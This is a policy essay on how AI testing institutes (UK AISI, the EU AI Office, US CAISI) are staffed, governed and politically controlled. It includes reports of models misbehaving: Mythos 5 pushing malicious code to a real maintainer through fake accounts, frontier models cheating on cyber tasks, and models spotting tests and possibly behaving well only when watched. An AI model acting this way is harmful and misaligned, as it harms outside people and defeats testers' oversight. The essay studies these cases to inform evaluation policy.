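In 2025 the FDA lost about 3,500 people, or 19 percent of its staff. *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026), in which the consultancy The FDA Group summarizes an analysis by Endpoints News, reports that the agency still met nearly all of its deadlines for the 53 new drugs it approved that year. The earlier relationship between staff and speed would have predicted a sharp slowdown. Bank analysts quoted in *FDA slows down on drug reviews, approvals amid Trump admin. chaos* did see a pattern of delays and expected it to continue.

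The two accounts may be compatible. A count of approved drugs leaves out applications still pending at the end of the year, and reviewers had begun work on many of the 53 before the cuts. A depleted agency can also meet a deadline by checking less. The effects would appear later, as withdrawals and warnings, if they appeared at all. Meeting deadlines in the first year is therefore weak evidence that the lost staff were unnecessary.

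When the FDA does slow down, companies usually have to wait to sell new drugs. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) examined what would happen if reviews took nine months longer. In the first year, only three months' worth of approvals would go ahead, and the rest would come later. The delay would harm patients, but no company could sell an unreviewed drug in the meantime.

An AI institute without the power to block a release cannot make a company wait for its tests. If testing a model takes nine months, the public may be using the model for most of that time, and the company may have replaced it by the end. A short-staffed institute therefore has to choose between testing fewer models and testing each one less thoroughly before its release date, which the company sets. The FDA's experience suggests that tests finished just before that date deserve the most suspicion.

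## What skills does testing a frontier AI model require?

A single evaluation of an AI model requires several kinds of expertise, so an institute can employ excellent machine-learning researchers and still test a model badly. In spring 2026, for example, UK AISI tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyberattacks, using 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the average pass rate on the expert tasks was 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4 percent for OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of UK AISI's longer attack simulations.

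A minister who reads "71.4 percent" has to trust a long series of choices behind the number.

### Access and the choice of dangers

Most frontier models run only on computers that the developer controls, so the UK AI Security Institute has to agree terms with the developer before testing them. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026).

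The terms of access affect what the results mean. Companies usually release models with filters that block help with cyberattacks. If the filters stay on, a low score may reflect good filters around a very capable model, so UK AISI has them switched off when it measures capability. Testers also need to read the model's full chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) say in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that they could not have understood a security incident at UK AISI without analyzing this text. Someone who knows how models work has to ask for these things, because a lawyer negotiating alone might accept access too limited to support the conclusions ministers will draw.

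The institute then decides which dangers to test for. In line with its early priorities, UK AISI has built tests covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous action, safeguards and effects on society. To make this choice, an institute needs people who know how attacks and accidents happen. Without them, it will probably test whatever is easiest. Government testers can also use national security information that others lack.

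Even a well-resourced tester can overlook a danger. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cyber exercises. Its pre-release testing had not revealed a risk of misconduct this serious. Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

### Designing the tasks

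In UK AISI's short cyber tasks, a model must find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. Longer exercises use cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build so that an attacker has to exploit several weaknesses in sequence. UK AISI's staff spent thousands of hours building its first sets of tests.

Test designers need to know the subject as well as the software. A programmer might accept a laboratory procedure that a biologist would recognize as useless, and wrongly report that a model can help make a pathogen. Cyber ranges, the simulated networks used to test hacking, lack active defenders, as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, so a model that takes over a range may still fail against a well-defended company. A test also can't show which model is stronger if every strong model passes it, and Help Net Security's *AI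 cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newest models are starting to exceed the limits of UK AISI's cyber tests.

Evaluators also risk relying too much on the developer's choice of tests. When CAISI, the US government's testing center, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it chose its main set of tests in advance so that the results could not influence the choice. According to DeepSeek's report, the model was competitive with leading American models. The model did worse in some areas on tests missing from that report, including a software engineering test that CAISI had held back.

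### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools and further training. It takes engineers with long experience making language models work. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe.

Suppose a simulated attack has ten steps, and failing any of them ends the attempt. A team gives the model basic tools and little time, and the model completes each step 70 percent of the time. Its chance of completing the whole attack is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 2.8 percent. If the team makes 20 attempts, there is a 56 percent chance that all of them fail, and the team may report that the model can't carry out the attack.

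A second team gives the same model better tools, more time and a way to check its own work. The model now completes each step 95 percent of the time, so its chance of completing all ten steps of the attack is 0.95^10, or 60 percent. This team would expect about 12 successes in 20 attempts. Even with the first team's setup, a criminal who made 100 independent attempts would have a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

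UK AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing a model can use during a test changes its measured capability and even how fast the frontier seems to advance. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), which is 40 times the limit used for one of the institute's main estimates of progress.

A model may fail a test only because the testers didn't bring out its full ability, whereas a success proves that it can do the task. Unskilled testers therefore err mostly by clearing models that deserve concern.

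### Running the model as an agent

To attack a network, GPT-5.5 had to act as an agent rather than just answer questions. It used software tools over many steps and received the result of each. Software engineers connect the tools, keep long runs going and build the sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to contain whatever the model does.

An ordinary technical limit can distort a test's result. One of Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments measured how often models attacked outsiders. In 153 of 200 runs, Opus 4.8 reached its limit of one million tokens before the planned end. Its 8 percent rate of attempted attacks might have been higher if those runs had continued. Anyone who had not checked why the runs stopped could have mistaken the effect of the limit for good behavior.

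### Grading and uncertainty

A computer can check whether a model found the flag in a cyber task more easily than it can check whether the model cheated. All five models in a UK AISI study tried to cheat on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and GPT-5.4 did so about 14 percent of the time. People who understand the task have to read the transcripts, or at least check the software that reads them, because cheating may otherwise be mistaken for hacking skill.

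Reading transcripts can also change how testers interpret a reassuring number. In Järviniemi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. But its reasoning for holding back mostly cited practical obstacles, not harm or the rules of the exercise, so it might well attack more often where attacking is easier.

Statisticians have to judge how reliable the scores are. GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by 2.8 percentage points on the expert tasks. Even if all 95 tasks had been expert ones, that lead would amount to fewer than three tasks, so the order of the two models means little. GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is harder to attribute to luck. If there were 30 expert tasks, each graded pass or fail, the margin of error around GPT-5.5's score of 71.4 percent would be about 16 points either way. Giving every model the same tasks makes comparisons more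 precise, but results on a small set of tasks are still a poor guide to performance on others.

CAISI's report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 has an appendix on item response theory, which estimates a model's ability from the tasks it passes and fails. Koop and Hanretty scored regulators' statutes in a similar way.

### Safeguards and the written report

Testers also try to get dangerous help from the model with its safeguards on. This takes people practiced at getting around safeguards and a subject specialist who can judge whether the answers would be useful. If the people trying to get around the safeguards are not very good at it, the safeguards will look stronger than they are.

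Testers also have to consider what users might do to a model after its release. In October 2026, UK AISI studied biological AI models that anyone can download and modify. It found that developers could effectively protect these models by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but that the protection might not last if someone trained the model further. A tester who stopped after the first result would have given ministers too much confidence in this method.

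The last step is to write for people who will not read the technical appendix, and important conditions can get lost in the process. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, under a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A government announcement that April, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, gave what is probably the same estimate as "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months".

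Rounding a doubling time of 4.7 months down to 4 raises the implied growth over a year from about six times to eight times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had meanwhile beaten the earlier trend, so the rounded figure may have been closer to the truth, but only by accident. An institute needs writers who understand the statistics well enough to object when simplifying a sentence changes its claim.

### The July 2026 incident

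In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It left internet access on and had the companies' cyber filters switched off to see the models' full ability. Both settings were standard in its cyber testing at the time.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which models acted against real people and organizations unconnected to the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

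This behavior began on 25 July. On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. The staff noticed the data through general monitoring, because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the exercise itself.

Several design mistakes contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions implied that the task had no permitted solution, although Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. The institute had accepted the risk of giving weaker models internet access, and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

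UK AISI had people who could build a difficult cyber exercise, but the exercise lacked security engineering, meaning tight limits on what an agent could reach and live monitoring that could stop it. This work takes defensive skills that an expert in attacking networks may not have. The institute's security team caught the problem, so part of the lesson is that security engineers should help design tests from the start. Järviniemi and colleagues call it "essential" to build test environments in which a model can't cause outside harm even if it tries.

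The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. Several teams worked on the repairs with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and most testing could resume around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for earlier incidents it might have missed. Reading them at ten minutes each would take one person about 6,700 hours, or roughly four working years.

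Companies and their contractors made similar mistakes. All four incidents that Anthropic assessed took place in exercises built by one outside partner, where an error had left the models connected to the internet.

### When models recognize a test

After the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cyber exercises to measure how often models would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. The tools in these simulations returned fabricated results, and the researchers also checked how often each model's chain of thought stated this.

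| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the results can overstate or understate the danger. If it treats its surroundings as fake, it may attack because there seems to be no victim, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. This could be true of GPT-6 Astra, although its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. If a model recognizes that the exercise is testing its conduct, it may behave well only for the test, which hides the danger.

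The second problem affects the most encouraging result, that Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5. The newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their conduct was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much the newer models' behavior improved and how much they got better at spotting tests.

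Testers also cannot accept a model's own explanation without checking it. In July, Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as part of the simulation. To see whether this explained the attack, the researchers recreated the situation in a simulator and edited the notes the model resumed its work from. Even after they added 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, the model continued the attack in every run. When they asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. They then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

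Anthropic first reported of its own incidents that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's statements. Avoiding this error takes skill in designing experiments, because testers have to change one piece of evidence at a time and watch what the model does.

Making tests more realistic is also an engineering problem. In an April 2026 trial, UK AISI put an agent in a sandbox and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

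### How many specialists does this take?

Published author lists give a rough idea of how many people testing requires. Järviniemi's report has six authors, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) has five. If each of UK AISI's five subjects needs five or six people, that makes 25 to 30. Another 10 to 15 could handle the testing platform, security, statistics, agreements with developers and reports, for a total of 35 to 45. The institute had a technical team of more than 30 researchers in May 2024, when it published its first results on cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and on safeguards. The estimate of 35 to 45 is probably a minimum, since author lists often leave out supporting staff and models now take much longer to test.

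About five or six of the testers would need a background in biology or chemistry, and a similar number would need to know how cyberattacks work. At least two or three more should specialize in cyber defense, to keep the tests contained.

Security clearance matters most for the perhaps ten people who use secret intelligence to decide which dangers to test for, or who handle the most sensitive biological and cyber results. Most other staff could probably work without access to such material. According to AISI's *Careers* page, the institute can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles.

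Sometimes only a small share of staff have experience with a particular kind of test. Four of the six researchers who investigated the July incident had also written the April case study. If those four left together, UK AISI would keep most of its staff but lose much of its experience in testing how models behave when nobody has told them to do harm.

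## How have the United Kingdom and the European Union staffed their AI oversight?

The United Kingdom began hiring AI specialists in 2023 and still has no law for them to enforce. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and then had to find people who could enforce it. Comparing the two gives some idea of what specialists can do without legal powers and how useful such powers are while specialists are scarce.

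### How UK AISI found its specialists

UK AISI started in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million in initial funding, and became an institute at the Bletchley Park AI summit that November. AISI tells applicants that many of its staff used to work at leading companies and universities. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, by Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that in less than three months the institute hired people with more than 50 years of combined technical experience at frontier developers. That was a fast start for a government, though the total could mean only ten people with five years each.

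The AI Security Institute's technical team grew from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to about 90 in August 2025. The institute then had around 250 staff in all, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025). In June 2026 the institute's advertisement for a new head, *Director AISI*, listed over 100 technical staff and about 200 in total. The share of technical staff therefore rose from a little over a third to at least half. The fall in the total may only reflect a different way of counting.

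### Exceptions to open competition

British law normally requires the civil service to recruit on merit through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, its recruitment regulator, can allow exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. UK AISI asked for help in 2024 because the people it wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), published by the Commission, describes the solution, a "class approval". This gives a department permission to make several appointments of a defined type, so it doesn't have to ask about each one. The department can get the approval before it knows whom it will appoint.

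In return, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioral interviews and regularly report its hires. The Commission first allowed a small number of posts, then more as its confidence grew, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organizations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists the most senior of these appointments. It records 15 at UK AISI between April and October 2025, including the heads of testing and alignment and the chief information security officer. All 15 were temporary, for 24 months each.

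Recruitment here is still mostly based on merit, despite the exception from merit competition. Technical applicants typically face a technical interview, a take-home coding test and two to four further interviews, one of them with a senior member of the team. This process probably reveals more about whether somebody can test a model than a general civil service competition would. But the exception removes the openness of a competition. A manager who does not have to advertise a job can offer it to acquaintances, and good candidates may never hear of it.

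The Commission's limits, monitoring and publication of names are meant to keep exempt positions from multiplying unchecked, as they did in American customs houses in the 1880s. These measures seem sensible, but the Commission helped design the arrangement it now praises, and it has not compared these recruits with people hired in the ordinary way.

The exceptions also mean that the institute can offer little job security. Unless it finds a way to keep them, all 15 senior recruits will leave between about April and October 2027. If everyone on a team of 100 had a two-year contract and nobody stayed on, 50 people would leave every year. UK AISI's actual turnover is surely lower, but a two-year contract gives specialists little reason to learn things that are useful only inside government. It also lets a department remove an awkward employee without a dismissal, much as Portugal's government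 did when it let its competition chief's term expire.

### Inside the government

Until July 2026, UK AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's last annual report (2026) names two parts of the ministry as "functionally independent", the Government Office for Science and a council on regulatory reform, but not UK AISI. UK AISI has no founding statute, so most of Hanretty and Koop's questions about a regulator's legal protections cannot be answered for it. The advertisement for a director describes a minimum stay of three years as an expectation, not a term of the contract.

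The lack of a statute mattered when Andy Burnham became prime minister. Within days, he merged DSIT with the business department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had "scattered" responsibility for technology policy across government. In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned (Koopman, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026). UK AISI ended up in the Cabinet Office. The move may well have increased its influence, but a prime minister could move it away from the center just as quickly.

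The AI Security Institute's leaders have close ties to the people they advise. Ollie Ilott, a former director, went on to run AI policy at DSIT, where his job was to "maximise opportunities and manage risks", according to the description quoted in Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. His office then handled recruitment for the institute's next director. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while serving as the institute's chief technology officer. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* announced that she would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

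These ties could help a warning reach the prime minister quickly, but could also make it harder to embarrass the people who receive it. The institute's design offers some protection. A director responsible for policy, national security and operations leads it alongside a chief research officer of equal rank, who is responsible for the science. The advertisement also asks for a director who can hold "difficult positions with senior stakeholders where evidence demands it".

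Some evidence suggests that the institute can speak openly. It published its own account of the July 2026 incident. The minister's statement to Parliament that September, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), listed the institute among the organizations whose agents had gone beyond their instructions. In November its directors wrote a public letter to the prime minister. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

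The letter is weaker evidence than the incident report. Burnham was calling for an international agreement on AI at the time, so the warning supported his case. A better test would be a finding that ministers did not want, such as a bad result for a company that had just promised a large investment in Britain.

### The change of name and remit

In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Performance report* says the new name reflected a focus on risks to national security. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025), the institute also stopped working on bias, copyright and freedom of speech. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, objected. By July the institute was recruiting experts on cybercrime.

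So ministers decided what the institute would study, and it hired accordingly. But the change was less complete than the name suggests. According to the Civil Service Commission's list, the institute appointed a data scientist for "societal resilience" that July and a lead engineer for "societal impacts" in October. It later published a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people.

Whether this counts as political interference depends on what independence should protect. Hanretty and Koop's definition concerns day-to-day decisions, and elected ministers have a good claim to decide whether public money should go to studying bias or cyberattacks. Changing a test result would be much more serious, but nothing about the renaming suggests that ministers did so. The choice of topics can also hide problems, however, because an institute that no longer tests for bias will not report it, even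 if its staff are honest and their jobs are secure.

### What Parliament has asked

Members of Parliament have focused on UK AISI's lack of power over companies. In October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then four AI companies, then UK AISI alongside senior officials. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, says that the institute's work has depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and that "both must be protected and strengthened".

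The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. They include weak protection for whistleblowers and the lack of a legal right to examine models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a release. None of the ten is about ministers' control over the institute. The committee wants the government to keep deciding what risk is acceptable, because it answers to Parliament. That is reasonable for decisions about risk, but it leaves open who would protect a test result the government disliked.

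In September 2026, another House of Commons committee did ask about independence, but at ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The agency's chair had taken a job with Anthropic and intended to keep both roles. In its letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee also asked whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough.

Later that month, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, which gave members good reason to worry about voluntary access. The institute got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They consider the institute "highly effective" and call its technical staff its most critical asset. But for those 17 days, over 100 specialists could not do an important part of their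 job on new American models, and hiring more would not have helped.

### Six units in Brussels

The EU AI Office does not have to rely on goodwill in this way, since its powers over developers are legally binding. It also has far more to do than test models. Transformer counts well over 100 responsibilities, and the European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics
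- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science

The office also has posts for a lead scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs. Only the compliance and safety units work mainly on enforcing the AI Act. Much of the rest of the office promotes AI, for instance by helping European companies to adopt it. Petropoulos and Reddel questioned in 2024 whether one organization should do both. An official who wants European AI companies to grow may be slow to restrict one, even without outside pressure.

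The total number of staff at the European Commission's AI Office is a poor guide to its ability to examine models. After the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, replied in June 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the people in that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

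Judging by UK AISI's author lists, testing models across its five subjects takes at least 35 to 45 people. The EU AI Office's safety unit is about that size, but not everyone in it is technical, and it has to supervise companies as well as test models. Specialists elsewhere in the office may help.

The AI Office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Half a year after that deadline, it reported "more than 140". That is a net increase of about 15, though the office may have hired more people and lost some of them.

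### Getting a job at the AI Office

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for contract staff that closed in September 2026, describes the hiring process. Applicants must be citizens of an EU country and know two of its official languages. They register in a database run by the EU's personnel selection office and fill in a separate form for the AI Office. When a post becomes vacant, the office searches for the best matches and may invite them to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview, or both. Applicants must pass the test to be hired, but passing does not guarantee an offer.

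Contracts initially last one year and can be extended to a total of six. A specialist might therefore stay three times as long as one of UK AISI's temporary recruits, but with less certainty at the start. Even with extensions, someone who joins in 2027 and becomes an expert on one developer's models must leave by 2033 or find another kind of post.

On paper, this is closer to classic merit recruitment than the British system, because everyone faces the same test and managers have less room to favor people they know. But a multiple-choice test cannot show whether somebody can draw out a model's full capabilities, so that skill has to be judged in the interview. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Transformer that selection took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. A long process presumably loses the best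 candidates first, because they get other offers soonest.

The citizenship requirement excludes many of the world's AI specialists, and officials also feel pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted in the same article that any fixed rule required this balance, and called it "an implicit political desire". The pressure sometimes gives the office a reason other than skill to prefer one candidate to another. This isn't patronage, since nobody is rewarding supporters, and a mix of nationalities may help the office win trust across Europe. Transformer also blamed low pay compared with AI companies, and many European specialists' preference for cities such as London and Paris.

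The most senior scientific posts were especially hard to fill. Petropoulos and Reddel complained in 2024 that, more than 100 days after its creation, the office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser. Both posts were still vacant in autumn 2025, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. Without senior scientists, the office will find it harder to judge junior ones and will probably find it harder to attract them. Still, the safety unit had recruited a researcher from Oxford and the research organization RAND, one from Google and one from UK AISI.

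The 2026 call is for about 40 posts during 2027, in four groups: technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The technology group covers ten kinds of expertise, including model evaluation, cybersecurity, and biological and chemical risks. The recruitment depends on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget from 2028, and the Commission has reserved the right to postpone or cancel it.

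Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the office's compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 staff. Even if all of today's 140 or so employees worked in those two units, the 40 new posts would bring the total to only about 180. Voss's number is a political judgment, and nobody has shown that 200 would be enough or that 100 would be too few.

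### What the AI Act requires of national authorities

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and authorities in each member state enforce most of the rest. Under Article 70, these national authorities must act independently, impartially and without bias. Governments must give them adequate money and equipment, and enough staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and risks to health and safety. Governments must also review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate. For the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, the Act sets only a general duty to develop expertise.

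These duties cover specialists and independence, two of the four claims about staffing, but leave the other two to national law. Article 70 sets no rules on how authorities recruit or when a government may dismiss their heads. It also sets no minimum number of specialists, so a country whose authorities employ three engineers could describe their resources as adequate.

Several countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that overseeing AI systems that act on their own takes deep expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to provide. Such systems also make it less clear which regulator is responsible. If an AI agent unfairly rejects job applicants, the cause may lie in the underlying model, which the AI Office oversees, or in the product built on it, which may be a national authority's responsibility.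 Both regulators would then need staff who can determine where the fault lies.

It will not be clear for some time which countries have enough skilled staff. In June 2026 the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which make up most of the Act's obligations, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay gives governments more time to hire but also makes hiring less urgent.

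### Specialists or legal force

| | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2023, by ministerial decision | 2024, inside the Commission |
| Total staff, June 2026 | About 200 | More than 140 |
| Specialists, June 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Over 40 in the safety unit, most of them technical |
| Contracts | 24 months for many specialists | One year, extendable to six in total |
| Who can apply | Nearly all nationalities for many technical posts | EU citizens |
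| Access to models | Voluntary | Compulsory since August 2026 |
| Can order changes to a model | No | Yes |

The British institute has produced more public technical work than the European office. DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. Several other governments' institutes use its testing software, Inspect, and it has given over £27 million to outside research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. The European office's best-known product is a code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. The office drew up the code with outside experts and developers, and by mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

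Several factors besides how each body hires could explain the difference. UK AISI started earlier and with more than twice as much money, £100 million against €46.5 million. It is based in London, where many AI researchers already live. Its job is research, which people expect it to publish, while a regulator building a case against a company has good reasons to keep its evidence private. A code that companies sign may also do more for safety than a dozen technical papers, and there is no common scale for comparing them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which rates both the British and the European arrangements, warns that its six cases can suggest patterns but cannot establish causes.

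If UK AISI tests models well, as most observers seem to think, then good testing does not require a founding statute or long-term job security. But the institute has done this work under governments that wanted it to succeed, and it has not had to keep its specialists through a serious dispute with ministers.

The EU's AI Office may provide better evidence. If it gets its 40 new staff in 2027, its powers over general-purpose models will already have been in force for some months, so researchers could compare how many models it examines, and how thoroughly, before and after the staff arrive. The FDA's early years were informative for a similar reason, since the number of reviewers changed while the rules on fees did not.

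## How has political control affected the US center for AI testing?

The US testing center, much like UK AISI, began in late 2023 by executive decision, without a founding statute, and tests models that companies hand over voluntarily. It has since been through a change of government, two name changes and the abrupt removal of a director, so there is more evidence than in the UK of what politicians can do to such a body.

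### From safety institute to standards center

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, placing it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that mostly works on measurement. In April 2024 Axios reported five senior appointments. Paul Christiano, who had run a team and pioneered safety techniques at OpenAI, became head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests. The other four were a chief of staff, a chief vision officer, a senior adviser and a head of international engagement. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

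Kelly left in February 2025, weeks after President Trump took office. NIST's director had already left. Later that month, news outlets reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees (497, according to Lawfare). The targets were employees still on probation, which typically lasts for the first year of a federal job. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, described the institute as "effectively done for" and pointed out that most of its staff were on probation because the institute was so new.

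The reported dismissals were planned, not completed, and the institute survived. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an earlier draft press release that kept largely the same responsibilities, and at that stage the planned name still included "safety". NIST (2025) confirmed that the center would stay inside NIST. Lutnick said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards were voluntary.

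The renaming seems to have changed the center's language more than its work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the center kept testing models, although many people had expected it to move from AI safety to speeding up AI. On 5 May 2026, it announced new testing agreements with companies. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none, CAISI explained, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By then, the White House had already intervened in the choice of the center's director.

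### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as the center's director on Monday, 20 April 2026, and was no longer in the job by that Thursday.

A Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. By the department's account, Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when it selected Chris Fall instead.

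Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the White House forced Burns out because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defense secretary had declared it a supply chain risk. The Post's anonymous sources also said that some senior White House figures had not known about the appointment in advance. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the Anthropic connection was obviously the reason and called the decision "a dumb but predictable own goal". He said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job.

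The two accounts don't really conflict, because the department never said why it wanted a different direction, and it did not suggest that Burns lacked the skills for the job. A former employer can be a legitimate concern when the director will be testing that employer's models, but the department knew where Burns had worked when it hired him. Most likely, the people who chose Burns looked at his technical record, and more powerful people then applied a political test.

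Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. His previous posts were not in AI testing, but he was an experienced manager of government science, so his was not obviously a patronage appointment.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). That is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which called Fall "the next Director" and praised the leadership he would bring, without mentioning a time limit. In a letter to Lutnick, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited public reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall (Khanna 2026). The department gave Johnson no further details of Fall's departure (*Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three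 months*). Several people with knowledge of the events say the White House removed Burns, but Fall's reasons for leaving are unclear.

Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only on 30 June, also took over as acting director of the center. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in early November.

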